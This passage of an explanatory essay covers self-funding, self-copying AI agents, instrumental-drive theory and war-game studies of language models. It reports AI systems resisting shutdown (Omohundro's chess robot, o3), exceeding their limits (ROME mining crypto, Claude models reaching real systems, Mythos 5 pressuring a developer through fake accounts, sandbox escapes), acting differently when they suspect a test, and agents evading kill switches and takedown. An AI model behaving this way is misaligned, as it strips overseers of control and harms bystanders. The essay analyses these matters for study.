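In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents could not yet earn a living. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and game development, at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

That figure is more than a year old and probably understates what today's agents can do. A higher success rate would greatly improve an agent's finances. If a client pays $200 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time earns an average of $5 per attempt, and loses money if an attempt costs more than that. At a 40% success rate, it could spend up to $80 per attempt and still break even.

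The index leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Its agents are given a project, whereas sami had to find one. An agent that fails more than half its clients might also get reviews too bad to win more work. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model that does well on an assigned problem is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. A better model may therefore produce more acceptable work but still face the obstacle that stopped sami.

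Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could also survive on one narrow activity, or work only when prices are favourable. They cite a developer's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, almost the same as sami's budget, although they do not give the agent's costs.

So far, speculation has been a far better source of money than work. The original Spore.fun agent, which sold a token, ended up with $114,000 in its wallet. That would cover the budget of sami, which looked for honest jobs and depended on an allowance, for more than ten years. The Spore.fun agent's own costs may have been higher, and a cryptocurrency balance can shrink quickly. Still, a developer who wants an agent to fund itself has a clear reason to give it a token, and the people who buy the token pay for the agent's independence whether or not they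 care about that independence.

### Who gets the profit?

An investor gains nothing from an agent that keeps all its earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three wallet arrangements. Each copy of an agent can have an independent wallet, all copies can share one with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of any surplus as a tax. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because both reward the developer.

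A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. The taxed version doesn't, so a developer could profit from agents without being able to control their spending. Qu and colleagues argue that developers might want this because independence protects an agent's income from account suspensions and changes in platforms' policies. But a developer could make an agent independent of the platforms and still keep a private off-switch. The stronger reason to give up the switch is to convince token buyers that nobody can interfere. People who release an agent as an experiment, or who do not want anyone to trace it to them, may also give up the switch.

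### Copying faster than removal

The second condition concerns an agent that can copy itself. Its line of copies persists if new ones appear faster than hosts and authorities remove them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose, for example, that each copy of an agent makes a new copy every ten days on average, and hosts remove each copy after an average of 20 days. Each day there are 0.10 additions and 0.05 removals per copy, so the total grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If hosts learn to remove copies after five days, removals rise to 0.20 per copy per day and the total halves about every week.

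A small group can die out by bad luck even when the condition holds. If each copy multiplies and disappears independently, the chance that one copy's line eventually ends is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, which is one half at the first set of rates. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines end is one half to the tenth power, or about one in 1,000. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because if all ten copies rent from the same company, that company can remove them all in an afternoon.

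The first condition also limits the second, because copies cost money. If each costs $60 to set up, a copy must earn $6 a day after expenses to pay for another every ten days. Sami was losing about $29 a day and could not have paid for a copy.

EternalSeedBox, the file-sharing network that Dogariu and Pouwelse designed, combines the two conditions. Its servers follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. Every 12 hours, each server checks how many days of rent it can afford. It may create a child server only if it would still have enough left to pay its own rent for a set number of days, and it gives the child 40% of its remaining bitcoin. A server about to run out of bitcoin sends what it has left to the richest server it can find.

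Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 shut down. The copying mechanism therefore worked, but the test could not show whether real users would pay for the service.

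Each server in the simulation had a "caution" value that set how much rent money it had to keep after having a child, from 81 to 114 days' worth. Children inherited this value with small random changes. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious lines to do better when income stopped, but they did not. Less cautious lines multiplied faster when income was high, so selection favoured them. Caution here only meant saving money, but selection could also work against any other inherited restraint that slows copying, including a rule against spam or fraud.

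### Can the hosts still switch it off?

Allen and colleagues argue, against the advocates of agent wallets, that money does not make an agent independent, because whoever operates the model or the server can shut it down. Buterin made a similar criticism of Automaton. CryptoRank reports that he considered the claim that it was sovereign inaccurate because it relied on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

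The projects described here support this objection. Spore.fun's developers could end any agent, and OpenLife's researchers could halt theirs. Automatons depend on Conway Cloud. EternalSeedBox rents every server from SporeStack. Each server also checks one online code store every minute and installs any update it finds, so whoever controls that store could shut down the whole fleet with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse regard this arrangement as a convenience for the experiment and mention a voting system that could replace it.

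Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, since an agent could spread its copies over several hosts and countries. It could also avoid the big AI companies by running a model whose weights anyone can download. One OpenLife agent already used such a model, Google's Gemma 4, on a local machine. But an agent that can't earn enough with a smaller model still depends on a leading company, and can lose its income as soon as that company closes its account.

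The objection also holds only if hosts notice the agent and want to act. Sealed hardware hides what a program is doing, and a company that rents out servers earns money from an agent that always pays. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (Marino, 2025) proposes testing what agents can do with a blockchain before release, extending fraud detection to their transactions, and building kill switches into smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. A kill switch has to be built in from the start. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) notes that stopping the Decentralized Autonomous Organization in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

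Hu and Fangting also consider what happens when an agent's owner dies or loses the keys. Their paper is speculative design, a fiction about a possible future, but the mechanism is realistic. The agent keeps trading and paying its bills, and nobody checks whether it still does what the owner wanted. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can restart it by adding funds to its wallet. They imagine an Ethereum standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their story, an agent evades the rule by hiring people to pass the identity checks for an owner who does not exist.

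## Why might a system with a harmless goal become destructive?

Conway Research told its automatons to survive, and Spore.fun's developers wrote reproduction into the rules. Omohundro argues that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources even if nobody gives it survival or money as a goal. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a system can reach hardly any of them once it is turned off. A tendency that helps with almost any goal is called an instrumental drive.

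### The chess robot and the plug

A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, which can be written as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and the utility function U gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

Omohundro imagines a robot whose utility function counts only games of chess won against good players. Suppose it wins one game an hour and would otherwise run for another 10,000 hours, but an engineer is coming to unplug it. If the robot lets her, it wins no more games, so its expected utility is 0. If locking the door gives it a 10% chance of staying on, its expected utility is 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance would give it an expected utility of 10. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even if it has no fear of death, because it can't win games while it is off.

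If the engineer is likely to keep trying, the robot's best plan may be to stop her permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The obvious remedy is to add a cost for harm. Suppose the designer deducts 5,000 wins for injuring someone:

| Action | Chance of staying on | Chance of injury | Score without the penalty | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the engineer unplug it | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
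| Struggle with her | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | −1,500 |
| Struggle, with a stronger arm | 60% | 50% | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| Lock the door | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 950 |

The penalty prevents the struggle if the robot is weak, but a robot that is stronger or has more games ahead of it needs a larger penalty. Locking the door hardly triggers the penalty, because it seldom injures anyone. The designer could deduct wins for obstruction too, and then for whatever the robot tries next. But with an enormous penalty, the robot might refuse to reach for a piece while a human hand was near the board. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen no evidence that designing good goals is extremely hard, but that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

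Real chess programs have never behaved like this. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches for the move with the best score, but it can only make chess moves, and its model of the world includes the board but no engineer. The argument therefore applies only to a system that can act outside its task and predict what will happen to it. An AI agent with a web browser and a wallet can act outside its task, and recent language models can often predict what will happen to them.

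### Money, copies and better code

The robot would also play better with more computing power, chess books and human tutors, all of which cost money. Its utility function favors robbing a bank to pay for them if the robot expects to win more games by doing so. Omohundro adds that getting resources early is better, because the robot can use them for longer and prevent others from taking them first. The robot could also get resources through honest trade or by inventing more efficient machinery.

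A copy of the robot can also win games, and it can keep playing if an accident destroys the original. If accidents have a 20% chance of destroying one robot in a year, separate accidents have only a 0.8% chance of destroying all three copies in different cities that year. Omohundro argues that each copy would still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

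The robot can also win more games by becoming more efficient. Suppose it can spend 100 hours rewriting its search program and then win 5% more games. With 10,000 hours left, it would win 9,900 × 1.05 = 10,395 games instead of 10,000. With only 1,000 hours left, it would win 945 instead of 1,000, so the rewrite would be a waste of time. The drives therefore strengthen each other. A robot that has protected itself from being unplugged has more reason to improve itself, and an improved robot misses out on more wins if someone unplugs it.

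The robot would also resist a programmer who wanted to add draughts to its goals, because that would leave less time for chess. But Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Without such pressure, he expects the robot to behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

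### Seven kinds of harmful system

Omohundro ranks harmful systems from bad to worse, on what he calls one ethical scale among others.

| Kind | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its makers meant it to be safe but designed it incorrectly |
| Simplistic | Its makers meant no harm, but its goal has harmful consequences |
| Greedy | Its goal is to control as much matter and usable energy as possible |
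| Destructive | Its goal is to use up as much energy as possible, as fast as possible |
| Murderous | Its goal is to destroy other systems |
| Sadistic | Its goal is to thwart the goals of other systems |
| Sadoprolific | Its goal is to create as many other systems as possible and thwart their goals |

The chess robot is a simplistic example. Somebody would have to want a sadistic system to build one, but a speculator could build a greedy one without meaning any harm, by giving a trading agent the sole goal of maximising its wealth. Such an agent would gather resources because that is its goal, not as a means to another goal.

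A carelessly chosen score can give a weapon a goal close to a murderous one. Suppose the designer of an air-defence system gives it a point for each rocket it destroys. The system can then score only when the enemy attacks, so if it were capable enough at maximising its score, it would have a reason to provoke attacks. The designer can avoid this problem by instead subtracting points for the damage rockets do and the cost of interceptors, because the system then gets its best possible score in peacetime.

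Omohundro claims that harmful systems are easier to design than safe ones. He argues that most simple utility functions lead to harmful behaviour, and that once people have the design of a powerful system, a small change to its utility function can make it harmful. A chess robot's goal fits in one line, while a list of everything the robot must not do would be very long. He also thinks that safe systems need more resources to match the power of harmful ones, because their safety limits constrain them.

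A goal that somebody writes out by hand can become destructive because the writer didn't rule out every harmful way of achieving it. Language models learn their behaviour from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of objections to murder and theft, so nobody has to list every objection. But a little extra training can still do a lot of damage. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, although nobody had trained it to be malicious.

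### What the theorems prove

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalized part of the argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), which Omohundro called a great start. They model a world divided into regions, where the system's goal depends on what happens in only some of them and its actions use up or produce resources. They prove that if the system can extract more resources from a region than it uses up in extracting them, and can use the surplus to advance its goal elsewhere, its best plan will not leave that region alone.

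For example, suppose a factory system's only goal is to make paper clips. Clearing a nearby meadow takes 2 units of energy and yields 10, and each unit makes one clip, so the system can make 8 more clips by clearing the meadow. It would still do so if it also valued leaving the meadow alone, but at less than 8 clips. So a weak preference for leaving people's property alone may not protect it, although a fence or a guard might, by increasing the energy needed to take it.

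In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how many goals lead to such behaviour. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and being off has the highest value in only 6. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for systems that plan far enough ahead, a choice that keeps more final outcomes within reach is best for at least half of the ways of assigning the values.

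The result depends on what counts as an outcome. If the owner may store the switched-off robot in any of three rooms, and the robot's goal can distinguish between them, there are three outcomes with the robot off and three with it on, so half of the assignments favour being off.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined this dependence on goals in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires as they are, and having more options later. He found no comparable general bias towards self-preservation or gathering resources, because random desires may just as well include a dislike of being on or of owning things. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to predictions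 of catastrophe.

Developers don't give systems random goals. Armies want rockets shot down and investors want profits, and a machine that is off can do neither. The goals that people pay for should therefore favour staying on more often than random ones do. But developers also train their systems to accept correction, which counteracts this tendency. Neither set of theorems can show which influence is stronger, since both describe perfect maximisers with given goals. Turner has since warned against using his 2021 theorem to predict what training will produce.

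### Do real systems maximise anything?

Perfect maximisation takes far too much computation. Omohundro calculates that a system with *S* possible observations, *A* possible actions and *N* time steps needs on the order of *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* computing steps to find the best action by a straightforward method. If all three numbers are ten, that is 10^21 steps, and the problem is still much simpler than crossing a road.

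Omohundro replies that systems with less computing power can approximate the ideal. As computing power grows, he expects the best design to progress from reflexes to learning, then to deliberation and self-improvement. Weaker systems may be unable to act on the drives at first, but the drives appear once the systems are powerful enough. He also points out that a system which does not maximise some utility function must sometimes act inconsistently. Suppose a trading program prefers asset A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays £1 each time it swaps an asset for one it prefers. After three swaps it has the asset it started with and £3 less, so its owners have a good reason to fix the inconsistency.

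A system can behave consistently without protecting itself, however. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a robot which twitches forever is maximising a utility function that rewards those twitches. Any behaviour maximises something in this sense, so we can predict very little from calling a system a maximiser until we know what it maximises. To predict that it will protect itself, we need to know that its goal extends beyond the present task, such as winning as many games as possible. A system that only has to win the current game loses nothing if someone unplugs it afterwards.

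Even a maximiser with a lasting goal may have reason to keep its off-switch working if it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that knows less about the value of its plan than its owner does. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the owner. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, and abandoning the plan is also worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting her switch it off.

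A robot loses this reason to defer to its owner if it becomes certain of its goal, or if the owner often judges wrongly. The second condition is a problem for the systems armies want most, because an operator with 1.5 seconds to judge each rocket will make many mistakes. The pressure for speed therefore also weakens a machine's reason to defer to its operator.

Omohundro also recalls less technical objections from his audiences. Some people shouted that economics does not describe intelligence, and others accused him of treating machines as people. He answered that the same logic applies to companies, committees and bacteria. That seems a fair answer to the second objection, since the calculation about being unplugged uses no human emotion. The first is harder to dismiss, because only experiments can show whether a trained model behaves like an economist's maximiser.

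### The ROME incident

An unrequested action fits Omohundro's account if it serves the system's goal. It may also be a habit accidentally produced by training, or a result of misunderstanding the instructions. An incident that commentators often describe as an AI agent escaping to make money was probably a training accident.

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were for traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins.

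According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had, on its own initiative, diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

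The team then sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories. It built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and produced examples of how to complete them safely for later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that the team tightened the restrictions on the model.

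The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. Mining resembles the drive to gather resources because it makes money. But money helps a system only if the system can spend it, and the team's account doesn't mention ROME trying to. The mining also took processors away from training. Such a drive would be a better explanation if ROME had bought computing power with the coins, or had mined more when a task was short of resources.

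The mining was more likely a side effect of training. An agent that tries many commands may happen to use some it learned from public code, and keep using them if training does not discourage them. This is an inference, because the team's account does not give the number of episodes that involved mining or the reasoning that preceded it. Safe examples may be enough to remove an accidental habit, but a real drive would probably reappear in situations the examples did not cover.

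### An ambiguous order to shut down

Self-protection is easier to test directly. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer might shut down before the model had finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

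o3's interference with the shutdown resembles the chess robot's behaviour, but it seems to have come mostly from misjudging which instruction mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind noticed that the instructions told the model to finish its maths problems without making clear whether the shutdown took priority. When they stated that it did, the interference stopped. A model trying to preserve itself would have had the same reason to resist the clear order. The result is only partly reassuring, because people give unclear orders under pressure. The Patriot battery that shot down the F-18 also acted on an order in a way that the person giving it did not intend.

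### Claude outside its test environment

Anthropic's models have done more damage than o3 did, because some of their tests were connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

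Four cases among so many transcripts do not show that the behaviour is rare in the relevant circumstances, since few of those transcripts would have combined a hacking task with a live connection. Still, these incidents are poor evidence of a drive, because the testers asked Claude to break into systems and wrongly told it that none of them were real. The main error was theirs, though a more cautious model might have checked.

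Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more troubling test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

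This comes closer to the chess robot than anything ROME did, because the assigned goal was harmless and the model tried to reach it by deceiving someone who had no part in the exercise. The model may have mistaken the developer for part of the simulation, but Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 makes that less likely. It reports that the model sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that readings of its internal states indicate it is aware of transgressing at the time. These findings are about the model in general, so they do not prove what happened in these nine runs.

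Mythos 5 was pursuing its task, though, and the published account of the test does not suggest that it was trying to survive or gather resources. The incident therefore supports the claim that a system may harm bystanders to complete a task, but gives little support to the claim that it will resist its owners. Because of incidents like this, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1.

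### Lower escape rates and suspicious models

Anthropic's latest tests suggest that training can greatly reduce this behaviour. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the two newer models is trivial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model, so the result matters beyond the vetted organisations that have access to Mythos.

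A rate of 39% is too high for an occasional slip. A plausible cause is that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks without sufficiently penalising how it finished them, which would make the behaviour a side effect of training that resembles a drive. The fall to 3.1% in Mythos 5.2 supports this explanation, because Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model and Omohundro expected the drives to become more visible as systems became more powerful. If the measurement is right, greater capability did not make this behaviour inevitable.

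But the measurement may be wrong, because Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 43% of scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% means it leaves in 5.4% of the others. If it suspects one in 90%, the same measured rate means it leaves in 31% of the others, not far below the rate for Mythos 5.

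The 43% comes from a different Anthropic test, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 in transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested affected Mythos's behavior. The score indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

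Suspicion that the network was fake may have led the model to do things it would not do on a real one, in which case the true rate is below 3.1%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

To help settle this, researchers can sometimes find the internal signal that accompanies a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. If Mythos 5.2 resembles Sonnet 4.5, the 3.1% is more likely to be too low than too high.

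## Can people intervene in time when autonomous systems interact?

Two armies can each give their weapons a reasonable rule and still end up in a battle that neither ordered. Suppose rocket batteries face each other across a border. Each side wants to deter attacks, so it programs its batteries to answer any attack with 20% more rockets than the other side fired. Then one side's radar falsely detects 10 incoming rockets. That side's battery fires 12, the other side answers with about 14, the first side with about 17, and so on.

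If the replies come ten seconds apart and an officer needs two minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and order a halt, the batteries will have replied 12 times. By then they will have fired about 475 rockets over an attack that never happened. The result depends heavily on how fast the replies come:

| Time between replies | Replies in two minutes | Rockets in the last reply | Total rockets |
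|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 21 | 64 |
| 10 seconds | 12 | 89 | 475 |
| 5 seconds | 24 | 795 | 4,710 |

The two booksellers' programs drove up their prices by the same kind of multiplication. If one side multiplies each attack by *a* and the other by *b*, the attacks grow whenever *a* × *b* is more than 1. Either side can stop the growth alone. If one keeps its multiplier of 1.2 and the other answers with only 80% of what it received, the product is 0.96 and the attacks slowly shrink. But a side's multiplier depends on its mistakes as well as its policy. An army that means to fire back as many rockets as it received, but counts 12 whenever 10 arrive, has a multiplier of 1.2.

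*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which national leaders write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. Small violations set off overzealous counterattacks, which cross more red lines. The leaders could try to call off the fighting, but doing so would make them look weak to their own citizens. People who have time to intervene may therefore not want to. The scenario is one of several imagined routes to human extinction, and the paper does not estimate how likely it is.

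### "Flash war" and the comparison with markets

Paul Scharre popularised the term "flash war" for a conflict that spirals out of control at machine speed, as share prices did in the flash crash of 2010. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that if autonomous weapons faced each other at close range in a crisis, both sides would want them to react instantly, so a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame could start the shooting. Neither army could test for this in advance, because the test would require the other's software.

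In some ways, comparing war with markets understates the danger of war. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, notes that people can usually recover from cascading failures in finance and on the internet, but that this may not be true of systems that select targets and fire. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. A collapsing share price also attracts bargain hunters, whose buying helps to end the fall, while an escalating battle attracts no one who profits by calming it.

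In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. An order reaches an exchange almost at once, but most weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to cover ten kilometres, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Faster decisions do not shorten those flights. A flash war is therefore most plausible where attacks take effect within seconds, as with cyberattacks, jamming, laser weapons and fighting at very short range. It could still set off a slower war, for example if an automated cyberattack accidentally spread into a nuclear warning network and officers mistook it for the start of a first strike.

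No flash war has happened. The closest case may be an accident between two American systems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's equipment warned the pilot that a missile battery was targeting him, and he fired a radar-seeking missile that hit the Patriot's radar but killed nobody. The warning was right that a radar had locked on, but neither system had identified the other as friendly. The exchange ended after one shot, so it shows how one mistaken response can provoke another, but not that such responses keep growing.

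### Language models as national leaders

Armies are also adopting language models as advisers. A model that takes half a minute to write a recommendation is too slow for a rocket duel, but it could influence a crisis that lasts for days. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional example in which American and Chinese leaders, each advised by an AI system, approve every step of an escalation and nobody slows it. At 5:15 the Americans follow their system's advice and order a show of force. The Chinese system interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first, and at 5:20 the Chinese leaders agree.

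In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored every action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike.

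All five models escalated at first, and none reduced tension significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat each chose nuclear actions about 0.2% of the time in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. The spikes may be more worrying than the averages for anyone supervising such a system. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that would have predicted it.

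These models date from 2023 and are far behind today's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched in violation of a supervisor's commands.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between different models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The games covered disputes over allies and resources, fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

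Payne reports that models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

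GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because it may include games with threats but no nuclear explosion. Payne ranks a threat of strategic nuclear strikes above actual tactical use, and seems to count any action above the threshold as having crossed it. In one game, Claude picked that threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

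*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates when eight models advised real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

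The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision were independent, a model that chose nuclear use in 1% of decisions would do so at least once in about 27% of such games. A 2% rate would raise that to 47%, still well below 95%, so the continuing conflict, the prompts or the way Payne counted threats must also have contributed.

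### Would models behave this way in a real crisis?

Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". They involved fictional states and set conditions for victory, and one prompt told a model that its opportunity might not come again. A model may respond to such a prompt by playing a ruthless character. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was simulated, but their eight nations were named after colours, so the setting was not very realistic.

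Small changes in wording can also reverse the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival in a board game. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt gave 37%. GPT-5.2 recommended one in at least 93% of runs whatever the language. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so the launch rates may be a poor guide to how those models would respond to an official who asked directly.

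Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower scores in that condition. A game may therefore make models look too aggressive and an obvious safety test may make them look too peaceful, but nobody knows which error is larger.

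Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that multiple-choice tests and one-off decisions can mislead when people treat them as measures of overall diplomatic judgement. Real governments can invent new options and pursue several aims at once. The experiments also leave out the official who would receive the advice and could reject it. Such tests can still be useful for narrow tasks.

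The inconsistency of the answers is stronger evidence than any particular launch rate, because it matters even if the simulations are unrealistic. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models also recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. Real strategy may partly explain that difference, but it cannot explain why answers to the same question disagree. An official who asks once sees a confident recommendation and cannot tell that asking again might produce a contradictory one.

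### When the person agrees with the machine

On March 23, 2003, the day before the F-16 incident, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the signal used to identify aircraft. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

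The board found that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Unlike the F-18 shootdown ten days later, shooting down the Tornado was a human decision, but the crew had little to base it on besides the computer's mistake.

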